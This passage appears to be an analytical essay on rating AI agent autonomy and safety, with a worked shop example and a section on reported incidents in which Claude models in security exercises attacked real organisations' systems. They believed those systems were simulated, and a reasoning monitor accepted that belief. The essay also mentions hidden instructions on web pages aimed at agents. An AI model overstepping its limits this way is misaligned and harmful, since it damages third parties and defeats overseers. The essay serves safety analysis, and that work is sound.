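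Two agents can each succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. Suppose the first always fails the same one task in ten, so its owner can give that task to a person. The second fails one attempt in ten at every task, so nobody knows which result to check. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64.

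Their safety score is less like aviation's approach. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the mildest kind, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Aircraft regulators would treat these two agents very differently, because they set much stricter limits for more severe failures.

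### Where the comparison breaks down

Metros can run without drivers partly because barriers keep people off the track. An agent that browses the web has no such barrier, and anyone can write a page with hidden instructions for it. Some agents can click and type anywhere on a computer screen, so their designers can't list every situation in advance.

An agent also has no fixed list of tasks. A metro train has twelve basic functions, while an agent receives a one-sentence request and works out the steps itself. A company can partly avoid this problem by allocating tools instead of tasks. Even if it doesn't know what an agent will work on next month, it can decide now that the agent may read invoices but not pay them.

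Frequent updates are harder to deal with. Airlines use the same autopilot for years, but a developer may replace an agent's model several times a year, and each replacement could invalidate earlier tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not settle when an updated agent counts as a different one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices suggest a partial answer, in which a developer could agree in advance which updates need only a standard set of tests.

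Stopping may not be safe either. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* describes an agent administering a computer system during a security incident, when most of its options are risky. If the agent stops halfway through shutting out an intruder, the intruder may keep their access.

Supervision also becomes difficult when one person is responsible for many agents. If 20 agents each ask for approval every three minutes, their supervisor gets 400 requests an hour and has nine seconds for each. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users who have to approve every action stop paying close attention.

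Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but users might also interrupt more because unapproved work goes wrong more often.

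Another program can approve actions instead of a person. The software developer Simon Willison considers this better than constantly asking a person for approval, but noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's version would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases.

These objections are stronger against a single grade than against operating limits. An unpredictable task justifies restricting an agent's tools, and a changed model justifies testing the agent again. The lack of a safe stop and the shortage of supervisors are problems for every scheme.

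### A coding agent with access to a live shop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent can read error reports, edit code, test it on a copy of the shop and release it to the live site. It can also correct customers' orders, but only after an engineer approves the change.

Single scales give this agent different numbers.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
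| Feng and colleagues | L4 | The engineer only approves important steps |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | A3 | The agent acts alone only where the engineer can undo the result |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | It is an advanced coding agent |

The shop's operations manager would learn from "L4" that somebody has to be available to approve requests. The grade doesn't show whether a request concerns one order or every order. The A3 and C4 grades also show that the shop has deliberately given the agent less freedom than it could use.

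Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions allow a comparison between this agent and an identical one that works only on the copy.

| Dimension | Live shop | Copy only |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 2 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 2 | 2 |

The manager can see that the live agent could do more harm than the one working on a copy, but their scores differ by only one point, even though engineers can reset the copy and can't easily recall a wrongly delivered parcel. The efficacy score is also uncertain, because a live database doesn't fit well into any of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three categories: simulated environments, environments in which AI acts through people, and physical environments.

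A function allocation takes longer to read but is much more specific.

| Function | Who performs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which faults matter most | Engineer | Operations manager |
| Find the cause and write a fix | Agent | Automatic tests |
| Release the fix | Agent | Monitoring program, which can restore the old version |
| Correct orders | Agent | Engineer, before each change |
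| Delete records, change passwords or make payments | Engineer | Second engineer |

Dayos would be stricter, since it doesn't let its agent release software to live systems.

The shop would also set operating limits, which a separate program checks before each release or change to an order:

- The agent can reach only the shop's own servers, and the network blocks everything else.
- A new fix affects only 1% of customers for the first 15 minutes.
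- An engineer is on duty and can respond within ten minutes.
- The latest backup of the orders is less than an hour old.
- The agent's model is a version that has passed the shop's tests.
- There is no major sale or security incident under way.

The right fallback depends on what the agent is doing when it leaves these limits.

| Activity | Fallback state |
|---|---|
| Editing code | The agent saves its work and stops |
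| Releasing a fix | The monitoring program restores the old version |
| Correcting orders | The database completes or reverses the whole change, then blocks the agent from making more |
| Using a password it should not have | The monitoring program cuts off all the agent's access and alerts the engineer |

An off-switch alone would not be enough. If the agent is converting 40,000 prices from dollars to cents and somebody switches it off after 15,000, a $20 item will appear as 2,000 in some orders and 20 in others. Whichever unit the shop's software expects, some customers will be charged 100 times the right price or a hundredth of it. The database therefore needs to treat the conversion as one change that happens either completely or not at all.

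With this description, the engineer on duty knows what the agent can change, when it has to stop and what state it will leave behind. The shop has to spend time writing and testing the description, and revise it whenever the agent gets a new tool. It is also no use for comparing hundreds of agents, where a grade would be quicker.

### When an agent does not recognise that it has left its limits

The IMO wants a ship's systems to detect when they leave their operational design domain (ODD). Claude models failed badly at this during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a more detailed assessment.

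The instructions in all four exercises stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The incidents involved different failures:

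- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.
- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
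- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Better detection would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Opus 4.7 needed a clear rule about which systems it was allowed to attack, and Opus 4.6 needed a fallback. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found a similar gap between identifying a risk and acting safely.

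The incidents also suggest that a separate checker might do better than the agent itself, especially if it doesn't rely on the agent's explanations. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

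An autonomy grade would not have revealed the problem. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours without step-by-step supervision, which is roughly L5 with or without internet access. Feng and colleagues consider L5 easier to justify in a closed environment, and a certificate for these exercises would presumably have assumed that the environment was closed. The certificate would have become invalid when the environment turned out to be open, but nobody noticed this at the time, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August.

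The conditions were unusual because the models had been instructed to carry out attacks and ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But its tests before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented all four incidents.

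### What would show that a grade predicts incidents

A simple comparison of incident rates between autonomy grades could mislead, because companies may give the most autonomy to the least dangerous work. Anthropic used Claude to score almost a million actions by agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. If most highly autonomous agents do routine checks, a high grade will look safe because the work is low-risk.

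Researchers would need to compare agents with the same model, tools and tasks. For example, a company could randomly assign coding tasks to an agent that needs approval for each release or to one that doesn't. If serious incidents occurred in one task in 10,000 with approval and two in 10,000 without it, each group would need about 235,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Two evaluators should assign the grades independently before the agents start work, then check what users actually do. An engineer who approves every request within two seconds is closer to an observer than an approver. IMDA recommends monitoring response times and how often people overrule an agent.

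The records should also include the number of opportunities for harm. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the actions in its sample, about 8,000, were irreversible. An agent that sends 1,000 emails to customers has many more chances to do lasting damage than one that reads a million files, so incidents per irreversible action would be a fairer measure than incidents per action.

The decisive test would be to predict incidents for agents that were not in the original data, first from their tools, permissions, tasks and reliability scores, and then with the autonomy grade added. If the grade made the predictions more accurate, regulators would have a reason to use it. Otherwise, they could ask for the other information directly.

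Developers can't collect all of this themselves. Anthropic sees individual actions by its customers' agents but often can't tell whether a person reviews the result later, or whether a financial trade was real or simulated. The companies that use the agents would have to report incidents, near misses and the amount of work completed without either.
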